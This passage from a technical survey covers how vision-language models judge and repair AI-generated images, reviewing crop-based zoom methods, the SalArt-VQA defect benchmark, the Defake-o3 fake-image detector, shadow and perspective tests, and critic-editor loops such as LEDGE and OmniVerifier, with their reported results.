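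Another test, in the supplement to *CodeV*, masks every crop, replaces it with noise or a random region, or removes it. This changed CodeV's written reasoning for 79 to 90% of the questions but its final answer for only 8 to 10%. For DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, 1 to 6% of the answers changed. The paper takes CodeV's larger changes as evidence that it relies on its crops, which holds for its reasoning but not for about nine in ten of its answers.

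### Training on questions that need a closer look

Zhao and colleagues suspect that the training questions lead models to ignore the crop, because a model that can answer from the whole image earns the full reward without using it. They repeated DeepEyes's training and measured the model as it progressed. Its accuracy on V* Bench without the tool rose from 71.9% to 83.3%, but the share of crops in which it reported an object that wasn't there also rose, from 51.7% to 100% of the crops without the object.

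Their model, FaithTwI, trains only on questions for which a crop still helps. Before using a question, they have the current model answer it several times from the whole image, and several times from the image plus a correct crop. They keep the question if

$$\text{accuracy with the crop} - \text{accuracy without it} \ge \delta$$

where $\delta$ is a minimum gain. Suppose the model reads a small label correctly in two of eight attempts without the crop and in seven of eight with it. The question stays in training. If the model later gets seven of eight right without the crop, the question drops out. About 23% of the checked questions passed.

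The method also gives a small bonus for correct answers without a tool, but only when the model answers a question reliably that way. With this bonus and no selection of questions, the model almost entirely stopped cropping within 24 training steps. With both, it cropped in 88.8% of its training responses at the end. Using the tool raised FaithTwI's score on HR-Bench 8K from 71.5% to 77.3%.

FaithTwI describes its crops correctly mainly because of its training before reinforcement learning, rather than because of selection. Zhao and colleagues first trained it on 1,000 worked examples, in which the text after each crop describes what the crop shows and whether the object is in it. Some examples start with a crop that misses the object. Without this training, the model recognized whether a crop contained the object only 51.9% of the time, compared with 94.5% for the full method. With the training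 but without the selection and the bonus, it reached 91.9%. The worked examples directly supervise the reasoning process, although the paper's abstract says that the method doesn't.

Zhao and colleagues made about 7.5% of the synthesized training questions unanswerable by hiding the relevant object. They also made the same kinds of edits to irrelevant parts of other images, so that the model could not treat signs of editing as proof that something was missing. Removing the unanswerable questions from training lowered the model's score on HaloQuest, a test of invented content, from 70.7% to 31.7%. A developer who wanted a judge to notice missing engines could take the same precaution by editing irrelevant parts of other photographs.

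### Feedback for the choice of crop alone

*CodeV*'s reward also makes credit hard to assign, because it combines crop quality and answer correctness into one number for the whole response. If the model crops the right place and then misreads it, training may discourage the good crop along with the bad answer.

*Learning Where to Look* (2026) addresses this with Observation Policy Optimization. It starts by analyzing wrong answers on V* Bench. Crops of the wrong region accounted for about 74% of Qwen3-VL-8B's errors (roughly 17 of 23) and 79% after training in the style of DeepEyes (roughly 15 of 19), though these counts are small. The model was also much less certain about the coordinates of its boxes than about the words of its reasoning.

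The method therefore uses most of its training attempts to try alternative crops. For each question, the model starts two responses and stops each at the first crop. If that crop's coordinates are especially uncertain, the method returns to the point just before it and generates other crops from the same text, discarding those that overlap too much. A separate VLM sees the question, the correct answer and one crop at a time, and scores the crop 1 if it contains enough evidence for the answer, 0 if it contains some and −1 if it doesn't contain enough.

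Suppose a judge of portraits tries three crops from the same starting text. The first shows the whole hand, the second shows half of it and the third shows only the wall, so they score 1, 0 and −1. Comparing these scores as GRPO does gives advantages of +1.22, 0 and −1.22. These apply only to the tokens that specify the crop, while the rest of each response gets an advantage based mainly on the final answer. If the judge crops the whole hand but miscounts the fingers, training reinforces the crop and can discourage the wrong count.

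With the same base model and data, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 92.7% on V* Bench after this training, compared with 90.1% after training with only an overall reward. On HR-Bench 8K, it scored 80.8% compared with 77.8%. The 2-billion-parameter version gained more on HR-Bench 8K, rising from 71.1% to 76.4%. The paper doesn't include a test that replaces the crops to check whether the model uses them, and CodeV's results show that a model can choose good crops and still answer that something visible in them is absent.

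Missing parts are a further difficulty for these rewards because the right crop shows only where the part should be. CodeV's reward checks whether a crop contains an object named in the question, so if the question is whether an aircraft's engines are visible, a close view of the bare wing could score badly. The evidence judge in *Learning Where to Look* is given the correct answer, so it could accept the same crop as proof that the engines are missing. Neither paper tests this case.

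## Correct alarms for wrong reasons, and flaws no crop shows: SalArt-VQA

A judge can flag a defective image and still be wrong about the defect. If it cites the lighting in a portrait whose only error is a sixth finger, a test that only counts flagged images will mark it correct. *SalArt-VQA* therefore tests whether a judge can locate and identify a defect, as well as detect one.

### Four questions about one defect

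The benchmark has 950 images and 3,681 human-written multiple-choice questions. Half of the images (475) contain an obvious defect. Annotators found most of these among about 13,000 pictures from Imagen 4, Midjourney and FLUX.2 klein. An image model produced the other 119 by redrawing one body part in a generated picture until it came out malformed. The comparison images are 356 real photographs with similar content and the originals of the 119 redrawn pictures.

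A model answers each question in a separate conversation:

1. Does the image contain an obvious defect?
2. Which of four named regions contains it?
3. Which of four boxes contains it?
4. Which of four descriptions fits it?

Questions 2 to 4 also offer "none of these", which is the correct answer for every comparison image. SalArt-VQA omits question 1 for the unedited generated pictures because they may have small flaws of their own.

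In one picture, a man holding a banana has an extra finger on his left hand. Several models flagged it, but one did so for a supposedly mangled right hand and another for the banana's peel. The table gives percentages for seven of the 20 models.

| Model | Defective images flagged | Real photographs wrongly flagged | Defective images with all four answers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.4 | 49.7 | 53.3 |
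| Gemma 4 31B | 86.3 | 31.7 | 33.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 83.4 | 6.7 | 32.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 47.6 | 0.0 | 11.8 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 33.3 | 3.4 | 12.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.6 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| GLM-4.6V | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| People | 100.0 | 0.5 | 100.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest recall and the best joint score, but it answered all four questions correctly for only about half of the defective images. It flagged but wrongly described the defect in 18.9% of them. In another 27.2%, it chose the right description but the wrong region or box. For 148 of the 475 defective images, none of the 20 models got all four answers right.

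These figures may overstate how often an alarm has the wrong cause. The region names use left and right from the pictured person's point of view, so a model that detected the extra finger could still pick the wrong hand. Because each question starts a new conversation, a wrong box doesn't prove that the model based its alarm on that region.

### Missed defects against false alarms

Gemini 3.1 Pro also flagged half of the real photographs. Suppose a developer has 1,000 generated images, of which 100 are defective, and the model flags the sound ones as often as it flags real photographs. It would raise 99 correct alarms and 447 false ones, and only about 53 of these 546 alarms would give the right place and description. On the same assumption, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite would strike a much better balance, with 83 correct alarms and 61 false ones.

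GPT-5.4 avoids false alarms by hardly ever reporting a defect. But some cautious models have useful information about the image. Qwen3.5-35B flagged 20.6% of the defective images but chose the correct description for 51.6%. Specific options can help a model use information that it doesn't use when answering a general question.

Specific options can also lead models to accept defects that are absent, as happened with the unedited generated pictures. Each of these pictures has the same options as its edited version, but none of the proposed defects is present. Claude Opus 4.6 rejected all the proposed defects in 96.3% of the real photographs but in only one of the 119 unedited pictures, and Gemini 3.1 Pro did so in none of the 119. These models apparently treat an AI-generated picture as suspect and then accept one of the proposed defects.

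Reasoning did not resolve the trade-off. *SalArt-VQA* tests three sizes of Qwen3-VL, each in a reasoning and a non-reasoning version. The reasoning versions flagged 3 to 6 percentage points more of the defective images and 1 to 8 points more of the real photographs. All six models got all four answers right for fewer than 3% of the defective images. The largest model rejected all the absent defects in 84% of the unedited pictures without reasoning and in 12% with it. The smallest fell from 69% to 10%, while the middle one rose from 0% to 11%. The benchmark doesn't test models with a zoom tool.

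### How a crop can confirm a wrong claim

A judge that crops has to choose where to look, and a wrong guess about the flaw leads it to the wrong place. In the banana picture, a judge might guess that the flaw is in the right hand and enlarge it. Fingers that curl behind a banana look short in a close-up, so the judge could take the crop as proof that the hand is mangled. Its verdict that the image is flawed would be correct, and the crop, the claim and the verdict would seem to a reader to support one another.

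If training rewards only the verdict, it also reinforces this crop. This does harm when the judge's score is used to train a generator. Suppose a group contains three pictures of the man with six fingers and one with five, and the judge flags the half-hidden hand in all four. All four get the same low score, so GRPO has no signal to favour the picture with the correct hand. An editor given the judge's comment would redraw the wrong hand.

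### Tying each claim to a box

A judge's claims are easier to check if it has to mark the place each one refers to. *Defake-o3* (Deng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to a related task, deciding whether an image is a real photograph or AI-generated. Its model, built on the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL, enlarges one region at a time, then gives a verdict and a general remark about the whole image. If it considers the image fake and finds clear local errors, it also lists specific claims, each with a box marking the place.

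Gemini 3 Pro Preview wrote the training examples for 16,000 images, half of them real. It was told which images were fake and could zoom into up to five regions of each, a limit that the finished model's instructions don't set. Three annotators checked every claim Gemini made about a boxed region of a fake image. They accepted a claim only if it matched what was in the box and described an error specific to AI generation. "Smooth skin", for example, didn't count because retouched photographs have it too. By majority vote, they rejected a quarter of the claims, even though Gemini had classified every image correctly.

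Deng and colleagues used these votes to train a second model, the Evidence Verifier, which gives each claim a score $s$ between 0 and 1. During reinforcement learning, a claim earns

$$r = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if } s < 0.5 \\ 2s - 1 & \text{if } s \ge 0.5 \end{cases}$$

The total includes every penalty but only the best positive reward and half of the second best. Two claims that score 0.9 and 0.8 earn 0.8 + 0.3 = 1.1. A third claim adds nothing if it scores 0.7 and lowers the total to 0.1 if it scores 0.3. This discourages the model from listing doubtful errors in the hope that one is real. The full reward also counts the verdict and how closely the claims match the annotated boxes and texts.

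The table compares the zooming model with two versions that Deng and colleagues trained without the zoom tool. GroundFake is their own dataset. FakeFrontier contains 2,000 real images and 2,000 from ten recent generators. Overlap is the area the predicted and annotated boxes share, divided by the area they cover together.

| Measure | No reasoning | Reasoning in text | Reasoning with zoom |
|---|---|---|---|
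| GroundFake, accuracy | 95.8% | 99.2% | 99.2% |
| GroundFake, overlap of boxes | 0.262 | 0.280 | 0.311 |
| FakeFrontier, real images recognized | 84.9% | 86.8% | 90.2% |
| FakeFrontier, generated images recognized | 78.3% | 95.3% | 94.5% |
| Images per second on eight graphics processors | 10.7 | 8.2 | 2.6 |

On FakeFrontier, zooming reduced false alarms from 13.3% to 9.8% and lowered recall by less than one point, but the model processed images at about a third of the speed. Deng and colleagues found a similar trade-off between false alarms and recall when they removed the rejected claims before the first training stage. The model then recognized 88.3% of the real images instead of 83.6%, while its recall on generated images fell from 91.6% to 90.4%.

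They also tested whether the claims would convince three other VLMs that an image was fake. With ordinary instructions, the zooming model convinced them about slightly fewer images than the text-only version. When the instructions warned that the evidence might be misleading, the zooming model convinced all three about more images. With Kimi K2.5, for example, it succeeded on 54% of images, compared with 38% for the text-only version. This suggests that its claims hold up better under scrutiny, although VLMs may share the detector's blind spots and people would be better judges.

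### Where the evidence for a flaw lies

Every defect in *SalArt-VQA* fits in a box, and annotators kept only simple scenes with a defect they could isolate. Other flaws have no such place. What a crop can do depends on where the evidence lies:

| Location of the evidence | Examples | What a tight crop shows |
|---|---|---|
| One small region | A sixth finger, a misspelled word, a melted logo | The error itself |
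| The relation between distant regions | Shadows that don't fit the light, wrong perspective, duplicated faces, mismatched reflections | One part that may look normal |
| The whole image | Waxy texture, inconsistent style, poor composition | A sample of the texture, but none of the composition |

A missing part is usually a local flaw, since a crop can show the bare wing where an engine should be, but duplicated faces are not. The instructions for Defake-o3 call for a single box around all the objects that a claim compares. If two identical faces are at opposite ends of a group photograph, that box covers nearly the whole width and enlarges almost nothing. A judge could compare two tight crops side by side, but it would first have to identify the faces as a possible match.

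### Two shadows that disagree

A generated picture, 1024 pixels wide, might show an empty square under a clear sky, with a post near each side edge. Each post is bright on the side facing the nearer edge, and its shadow runs straight toward the opposite edge. One sun couldn't cast both shadows, because its rays are practically parallel, so the shadows of upright posts on flat ground should point in the same direction.

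| What the judge inspects | Where the light seems to come from | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Left post and its shadow | The left | Sound |
| Right post and its shadow | The right | Sound |
| Both posts together | Both sides | Wrong |

Each post matches its own shadow, so zooming in on either crop reveals no error. Under ArtifactLens's "or" rule, the image counts as sound because both crops do. A crop that included both posts would span about 700 pixels, and enlarging it to the full width would magnify it only about 1.5 times.

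Even when it looks at both shadows, the judge also has to work out where the light and the camera are, because correct shadows can point in different directions in an image. If the sun were behind the camera, the shadows would run away from the viewer and lean towards each other, as railway tracks seem to. A lamp between the posts would throw them in opposite directions.

### Tests of shadows, reflections and perspective

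In *Where Did the Light Come From?*, Morita, Kitada and colleagues (2026) tested 21 VLMs on shadows in 458 real scenes. They made a wrong version of each scene by mirroring an object together with its shadow and leaving the background unchanged. They also made a version without the shadow. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Task | GPT-5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | People | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
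| Say whether a visible shadow falls to the left or right | 88.1 | 92.4 | 97.6 | 50.0 |
| Say where a removed shadow should fall (three choices) | 46.4 | 50.8 | 85.7 | 33.3 |
| Choose the correct image over the mirrored one | 54.1 | 63.0 | 90.9 | 50.0 |

The open models averaged 51.4% on the last task, and many always chose the same side whatever the images showed. They scored 79.9% when the wrong image had no shadow. VLMs can therefore notice that a shadow is missing and see which way a shadow points, but can't tell whether that direction fits the scene. This agrees with FOCUS, where physical plausibility was the hardest group of errors.

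A control experiment shows how easily a local clue can inflate such results. When Morita and colleagues rotated only the shadow, the open models recognized the correct image 64.0% of the time. But a rotated shadow often has a shape that the object couldn't cast under any light, and a crop of the object and its shadow would reveal this. An image editor then redrew the shadows with believable shapes. On the 98 results that annotators found free of visible traces of editing, accuracy was 52.3%.

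Prompting the open models to reason step by step didn't help, even with a reminder to check neighbouring shadows and the sky, but using an image editing model did. A VLM prompted FLUX.1 Kontext to add a shadow to the shadowless version of the image, without specifying a direction, and then read the direction of the new shadow. This raised the open models' average on the three-way task from 35.6% to 58.9%. When Morita and colleagues supplied shadows in random directions instead, the result was at chance, so the useful information came from the image model.

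The same method raised the average on the paired images from 51.4% to 73.5%, and the best open model reached 89.6%. That gain is harder to interpret because a VLM could find the correct image by matching the object's position alone if FLUX drew its shadow beside the unmirrored object, as in the direction task. A generator trained on this judge's scores might also make the same errors about light as the image model.

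For the picture with two posts, a simpler method that might work is to have the judge read each shadow separately and software compare the answers. If Gemini 3.1 Pro reads each direction correctly 92.4% of the time and its errors are independent, the comparison would be right in about 86% of such scenes ($0.924^2 + 0.076^2$). Perspective and multiple lamps would make real scenes harder.

#### Learning how the error was made

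A model trained on examples of bad physics can also flag a faulty image correctly but give the wrong reason. In *Do Vision Models Learn Physical Constraints or Rendering Shortcuts?*, Esfahani, Salem and colleagues (2026) used 3D software to render 500 scenes, each in one correct version and ten with different errors in shadows, reflections, support, highlights or the order of objects in depth. After training, LLaVA-1.5-7B flagged 99.6% of the faulty images in new scenes but identified the correct category in only 63.7% of all images.

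Its F1 score, averaged over the eleven categories, was 64.0%, compared with 82.0% for people. It fell to 40.8% when the same kinds of errors were made by a different method. For example, a wrong shadow can be made by moving the light or by pasting in a shadow rendered under another light. The model had evidently learned traces of the method as well as the physics.

In an earlier pilot, the model correctly named every missing shadow but only 39% of missing reflections and 12% of shadows with the wrong direction. In some of these errors, the model noticed the flaw but confused it with a similar category. Esfahani and colleagues also note that the box around an affected region may not contain all the evidence. A box around a wrong shadow can leave out the light source, so a judge could get a perfect score for the box without identifying why the shadow is wrong.

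#### Perspective

*Seeing Isn't Knowing* (2026) tested perspective with real photographs of two similar objects, taken from two positions so that a different object was closer each time. The model had to say from each photograph which object was physically larger. Gemini 2.5 Flash contradicted itself on 23 of 35 pairs, so at least one of its two answers was wrong in each of those pairs. A tight crop of one object would not have helped, because it would have removed the context needed to estimate the object's distance.

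Geometry software can measure some perspective errors directly. Lines that are parallel in a scene, such as the edges of a straight road, should meet at a common vanishing point when extended in the picture. *ControlVP* (2025) uses a vanishing-point detector to measure how well corrected pictures from three generators match a chosen target. The measurement doesn't depend on a VLM's expectations, but a judge would still have to determine which lines should be parallel and where they should meet. *ControlVP* does not test the detector as a tool for a VLM.

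### Flaws of the whole image

A judge can't put a useful box around a style or a composition. Defake-o3 comments on the whole image without a box, and Deng and colleagues don't count that comment as verifiable evidence. In five of six additional examples in their paper, the comment is that the picture looks too smooth or waxy. Annotators would have rejected "smooth skin" as a boxed claim, but nobody checked the general comments in the same way.

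Crops are of limited use in judging these flaws. They can enlarge a patch of waxy skin, but they remove the rest of the picture, which the judge needs to assess composition or consistency of style. Crops slightly worsened Q-DeepSight's ratings on KADID, which is consistent with this, but KADID contains damaged photographs, so the result is weak evidence about unbalanced composition or mixed styles in generated images.

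Changes to the whole image can also affect a detector that zooms. Slight blur lowered Defake-o3's accuracy on FakeFrontier from 92.3% to 87.5%, while halving the width and height lowered it only to 91.8%. Both changes remove fine detail, so lost detail alone probably doesn't explain the larger drop. The model may also have reacted to the blurred look.

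## Checking and repairing images in a loop: LEDGE

If a judge can say what is wrong with an image and where, a developer can try to repair the image instead of discarding it. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 do this in a loop:

1. A generator makes an image from the prompt.
2. A VLM called the critic compares the image with the prompt. If it finds an error, it writes an instruction, such as "Change the color of the pizza to blue."
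3. An image editing model, the editor, carries out the instruction.
4. A verifier checks the result. This can be the critic again, another VLM or a detector.
5. The system keeps the new image, tries again or goes back to an earlier image.

An edit can make a failed image pass (a repair) or a passing image fail (a regression). When an image still fails at the end, the critic may have given a wrong instruction, or the editor may have failed to carry out a correct one. In *LEDGE*, Agarwal, Gangrade and colleagues (2026) separated these causes by giving one editor the same images with instructions from different sources.

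### Correct instructions from the benchmark's verdicts

Agarwal and colleagues used the detector-based benchmark GenEval. They generated 2,212 images from its prompts with Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old and weak generator, and another 2,212 with the stronger Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

GenEval gives a reason for each failure, for example that at least four handbags were required and only two were detected. A program turns this into an instruction to add two more handbags so that there are exactly four. The paper calls these oracle instructions because they depend on the benchmark's verdict, which a critic doesn't have in normal use. The editor was VAREdit, an 8-billion-parameter model.

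The baseline critic is the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL without further training. It can edit an image, keep it or mark it for review, and only editing changes the image. The trained critic is the same model fine-tuned on 1,530 images with oracle labels, which Stable Diffusion 1.5 generated from other prompts.

| Generator and source of instructions | Average over tasks | Share of all images | Repairs | Regressions |
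|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD 1.5, no edits | 42.2% | 40.1% | | |
| SD 1.5, generic instruction | 49.9% | 48.4% | 246 | 63 |
| SD 1.5, baseline critic | 50.9% | 49.3% | 226 | 23 |
| SD 1.5, trained critic | 59.4% | 58.3% | 420 | 18 |
| SD 1.5, oracle | 64.3% | 63.3% | 512 | 0 |
| SD 3.5 Large, no edits | 72.0% | 70.9% | | |
| SD 3.5 Large, baseline critic | 74.1% | 73.1% | 59 | 11 |
| SD 3.5 Large, trained critic | 76.0% | 75.1% | 109 | 16 |
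| SD 3.5 Large, oracle | 81.2% | 80.3% | 209 | 0 |

Repairs and regressions add up directly to the share of all images that pass. Of the Stable Diffusion 1.5 images, 888 passed before editing, so the result for the baseline critic is

$$\frac{888 + 226 - 23}{2212} = \frac{1091}{2212} \approx 49.3\%$$

The average over GenEval's six tasks is higher, at 50.9%, because it weights each task equally. The tasks have between 320 and 400 images each, and the two hardest for this generator, position and two colours, have 400 each, so they count for more in the share of all images.

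The oracle never edits a passing image, so it has no regressions, but this explains little of its lead over the baseline critic on Stable Diffusion 1.5. Even without its 23 regressions, the baseline critic would have ended with only 50.4% of all images passing, compared with the oracle's 63.3%.

### An instruction that ignores the image

For every image, the generic instruction in the table quotes the prompt and tells the editor to make the image match it, or to leave the image unchanged if it is already correct. It repaired 20 more images than the baseline critic but broke nearly three times as many as the critic did. The difference in their overall results is not statistically significant. Agarwal and colleagues conclude that the critic's advantage comes from leaving correct images alone, not from giving more useful instructions.

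The rates per edit are more mixed. The baseline critic edited only 698 of the 1,324 failed images and repaired 32% of those, while the generic instruction repaired 19% of all failed images. The critic may have chosen easier cases, but its instructions may also have helped. On passing images, specific instructions were much riskier. The critic edited 65 of them and broke 23, or 35%, while the generic instruction broke 7%. If the critic wrongly reports a missing dog, an editor that follows its instruction will add an extra one.

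Regressions matter more for a strong generator because more of its images already pass and could be broken. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large had 1,568 passing and 644 failed images. At the rates seen on the older generator, the generic instruction would repair about 120 of the failed images and break about 111 of the passing ones, a net gain of about nine images.

### What the critic gets wrong

The baseline critic named the right error and object in 39% of the failed images. It marked 35% for review, kept 12% as correct and gave a wrong diagnosis for 13%. When it chose to edit a failed image, its diagnosis was right about three quarters of the time, so much of its weakness comes from marking images for review instead of diagnosing them. For position failures, the share marked for review was 58%.

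When the detector found too few objects, the critic wrote 84 instructions to remove objects and only 33 to add them. The detector may have missed some objects in some of these cases.

Training made Qwen3-VL a much more accurate critic. Without training, but using the trained critic's output format, it listed exactly the same edits as the oracle for 33.3% of failed images. After training, it did so for 70.8%. The share of passing images it edited also fell from 22.0% to 6.5%. The same training raised the task average from 52.4% to 56.5% with Molmo, a VLM from another family.

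Some errors can be guessed without looking at the image. A weak generator fails GenEval's templated prompts in predictable ways, so a rule that always names the most common error for the task got 49.1% of failed images exactly right. It beat the trained critic on counting and colours. But because the rule always names an error, it is wrong on every correct image. Over all 2,212 images, it was right for 29.4%, compared with 79.9% for the trained critic.

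The trained critic closed 63% of the gap between the baseline critic and the oracle on images from the generator used in its training, but only 27% on images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

### What the editor could not repair

Even with correct instructions, VAREdit left 812 of the 1,324 failed Stable Diffusion 1.5 images (61%) and 435 of the 644 failed Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large images (68%) unrepaired. A second editor, FLUX.1 Kontext, also left 61% of the Stable Diffusion 1.5 failures unrepaired, so the problem isn't specific to VAREdit.

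Counting was the hardest task, followed by position. For images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, LEDGE repaired 19% of counting failures and 29% of position failures. In 56% of the unrepaired images from this generator, an object that the editor should have added was still missing. In about 10%, the edit broke a requirement that the image had met before. Among unrepaired images from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the most common problem was an object still in the wrong place (49%).

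The editor can repair some of these images. Of the 246 images it repaired with the generic instruction, 81 (a third) were ones it failed to repair with the oracle's instruction. A different wording can therefore succeed where a correct instruction failed, so a loop that tries several times should repair more images than LEDGE's single attempt.

Agarwal and colleagues also tried regenerating failed images instead of editing them. In a sample with 374 failed images, regenerating each one with a new random seed fixed 16%, while editing with oracle instructions fixed 37%. For counting, regenerating worked about as well as editing, fixing 15 of 58 failures compared with 13 for editing.

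### How many repairs were real

GenEval's detector supplied the oracle's instructions, the training labels and the final scores, so an edit that changes only the detector's output counts as a repair. To test for this, one annotator checked a sample of repairs for visible defects and for agreement with the prompt, without knowing which method had produced each image. The annotator confirmed 72 of 100 repairs on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 58 of 60 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large.

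A second sample had 40 repairs per method, all on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The annotator confirmed 80% of the repairs for the baseline critic, 60% for the trained critic and 70% for the oracle. Multiplying each method's total repairs by its rate and subtracting its regressions gives net gains of about 158 images for the baseline critic, 234 for the trained critic and 358 for the oracle. This shrinks the trained critic's lead over the baseline critic from 9.0 percentage points of all images to 3.4. The estimate is rough because it relies on one annotator and only 40 repairs per method.

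Confirming that the edited image is correct doesn't show that the original was wrong. The human ratings collected by Kamath and colleagues imply that at least 24% of GenEval's rejections for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large were mistakes. At that rate, about 157 of the 644 failures here needed no repair, and some of the images the editor seems unable to fix may already be correct.

Agarwal and colleagues also scored the Stable Diffusion 1.5 images with T2I-CompBench's automatic judges, which were not used in training. The average score was 47.5 without edits, 53.9 with the baseline critic, 61.2 with the trained critic and 61.5 with the oracle. The trained critic still beat the baseline critic, by 7.3 points, but the oracle led the trained critic by only 0.3. Part of the oracle's larger lead on GenEval therefore probably came from fitting its edits to GenEval's detector.

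### When to stop and when to go back

LEDGE allows one edit per image. A loop with several rounds needs a stopping rule and some protection against edits that make the image worse. *Generative Universal Verifier as Multimodal Meta-Reasoner* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduces OmniVerifier, a VLM trained to check images. *OmniVerifier-M1* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents a successor that marks errors with boxes. *Iterative Refinement Improves Compositional Image Generation* (Jaiswal, Prabhudesai and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop for prompts with many requirements. *EditAgent* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that edits existing images at a user's request, and *CRAFTER* (2026) describes one for scientific figures.

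| Loop | Stops when | What happens after a bad edit |
|---|---|---|
| OmniVerifier and OmniVerifier-M1 | The verifier accepts the image, or after ten rounds | The next edit starts from the bad image |
| Jaiswal and colleagues | The critic chooses to stop, or the budget runs out | The critic can go back one image or start again |
| *CRAFTER* | The image reaches set scores, or after three rounds | The system returns to the best image so far |
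| EditAgent | The judge accepts a candidate, or after two retries per step | New candidates start from the last accepted image |

Stopping at the first acceptance has a weakness, because every round gives the verifier another chance to accept a bad image. Suppose that each edit repairs an image with probability $r$, and that the verifier accepts every repaired image but also wrongly accepts an unrepaired one with probability $q$. If the rounds are independent, the share of accepted images that are really repaired is

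$$\frac{r}{r + (1-r)\,q}$$

With $r$ and $q$ both at 0.2, this is 56%. Ten rounds would get 99% of the images accepted, but 44% of those would still be defective. More rounds increase the number of accepted images but not the share of them that are sound.

### OmniVerifier and the quality of the verifier

The verifier's reliability is therefore crucial. Zhang and colleagues measured it with ViVerBench, a set of 3,594 true-or-false questions in 16 tasks. Most are about whether an image matches a description, and others involve mazes, charts or robot movements. People answered 93.2% correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 did best among the nine leading models tested, with 74.5% and 74.4%. Guessing would get 50%. On counting, Gemini scored 69.8% and people 91.8%.

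OmniVerifier's training examples came from complex images with matching descriptions. Errors were introduced by either changing the description or redrawing one object in the image. Reinforcement learning on about 28,000 examples raised the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL's score on ViVerBench from 57.0% to 65.3%. OmniVerifier is still wrong about a third of the time on this test, where half the answers are "true".

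OmniVerifier was good enough to improve a loop of checking and repairing images. It outputs true or false and, if the output is false, writes an instruction for the editor. The table shows results with Qwen-Image on T2I-ReasonBench, whose prompts require some reasoning, and GenEval++, whose prompts combine counts, colours and positions.

| Method | T2I-ReasonBench | GenEval++ |
|---|---|---|
| One image, no edits | 55.5 | 67.5% |
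| Loop with untrained Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 57.4 | 68.2% |
| Best of ten images, chosen by OmniVerifier | 58.1 | 69.3% |
| Loop with OmniVerifier | 59.2 | 71.8% |

The loop did slightly better than choosing from ten separate images and took about 47% of the time, since it can stop early.

A written instruction can still leave the editor unsure which object it refers to, for example when a picture contains several similar hands. OmniVerifier-M1, built on Qwen3-VL-8B, adds a box around the error and a command to add, delete or modify something. In training, the model is rewarded according to how much its box overlaps with the correct one. The paper says that such boxes work better than written explanations as a training signal, but the two versions scored 67.1% and 67.0% on ViVerBench. Training with boxes was faster, at 8.7 minutes per step instead of 11.1, because a simple calculation replaces the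 second model needed to check each explanation.

In those runs, a box earned a reward only if the true-or-false verdict was also correct. Training the verdict and the box as separate tasks raised the score to 68.0%, compared with 65.4% for the untrained model. In a loop with RePlan, an editor that works on marked regions, OmniVerifier-M1 raised the score on WISE, a test of world knowledge, from Qwen-Image's 0.62 to 0.68. The untrained Qwen3-VL reached 0.65 in the same loop. These results measure the whole system, so they don't show how much the boxes contributed.

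### Several edits or several images

A loop uses more compute than generating one image, so a fair comparison gives the generator the same compute to make more images. Jaiswal and colleagues counted each call to the generator or editor as one unit of compute. The table shows how often images made with Qwen-Image met every requirement in ConceptMix prompts that had five to seven.

| Budget | All images separate, best one chosen | Two sequences of edits | One sequence of edits |
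|---|---|---|---|
| 4 calls | 41.1% | 41.3% | 48.4% |
| 8 calls | 44.8% | 57.6% | 60.0% |
| 16 calls | 52.1% | 69.6% | 69.2% |

The comparison leaves out the calls to the critic, which a sequence needs after every image, so the total computation isn't quite equal, but the gap is still large. An obvious explanation is that an image generated separately has to meet every requirement at once. If a generator met each of seven requirements 60% of the time, independently, only 2.8% of its images would meet all seven, and the best of 16 would do so about 37% of the time. An editor only has to fix the roughly three requirements that failed, provided it leaves the others intact.

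Returning to an earlier image helps when an edit goes wrong. For a prompt describing a lively flamingo dancing in a rainforest, the critic's instruction to make the bird more animated led the editor to produce something like a cartoon. The critic then returned to the previous image, and its new instruction was to spread the bird's wings. But removing the option to go back lowered the share of solved prompts only from 69.7% to 68.0%, and also removing the option to start again lowered it to 67.3%.

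Either the verifier or the editor can make the loop fail. For a prompt about a heart-shaped giraffe, the verifier didn't detect that the giraffe had an ordinary shape, so the loop didn't correct it. In another case, the editor could not put a carrot in front of a pine tree. The critic's instructions include a warning that the verifier is sometimes wrong about counts.

### EditAgent and a judge with more evidence

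Xu and colleagues reached the opposite conclusion about long sequences for editing existing photographs. They compared two strategies with four edited images each. In one, the system kept editing its latest result. In the other, it made two candidates from the original photograph and, if the judge rejected both, revised the prompt and made two more from the original. Five professional retouchers preferred returning to the original for 102 of 144 requests and editing the latest result for 28, with 14 ties.

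This is probably because an edited photograph has to stay faithful to its source, while an image made from a prompt has no source to preserve. Small errors build up when each edit starts from the last one. The preferred strategy also uses the judge's feedback, so the result supports starting each correction from the source rather than giving up on correction.

EditAgent's judge receives the images along with a record for each candidate, which contains a map of what changed, close-ups of the edited region, and measurements of colour and geometry. In one example, a close-up shows a blurred check pattern where a tool had removed an object.

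To test these records, the retouchers marked every usable result in 600 sets of candidate edits, and 515 sets had at least one. Without records, Qwen3.8-27B picked a usable result in 71.6% of those 515 sets when it scored candidates singly and in 73.6% when it compared them. With records, it picked one in 81.3%. The gain was largest for image enhancement, where the correct result looks much like the source. For these edits, comparing candidates without records lowered accuracy from 65.0% to 36.8%, and adding records raised it to 80.3%. Six other VLMs also improved with records, but the test added close-ups and measurements together, so it doesn't show how much the close-ups helped on their own.

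A later edit can undo an earlier one. In another example, a request for more daylight made a frosted window clear again. EditAgent therefore compares each new result with the earlier ones and tries one repair if the image no longer satisfies an earlier request. This process takes roughly ten times as long as using the editor alone.

### When critic and verifier share a blind spot

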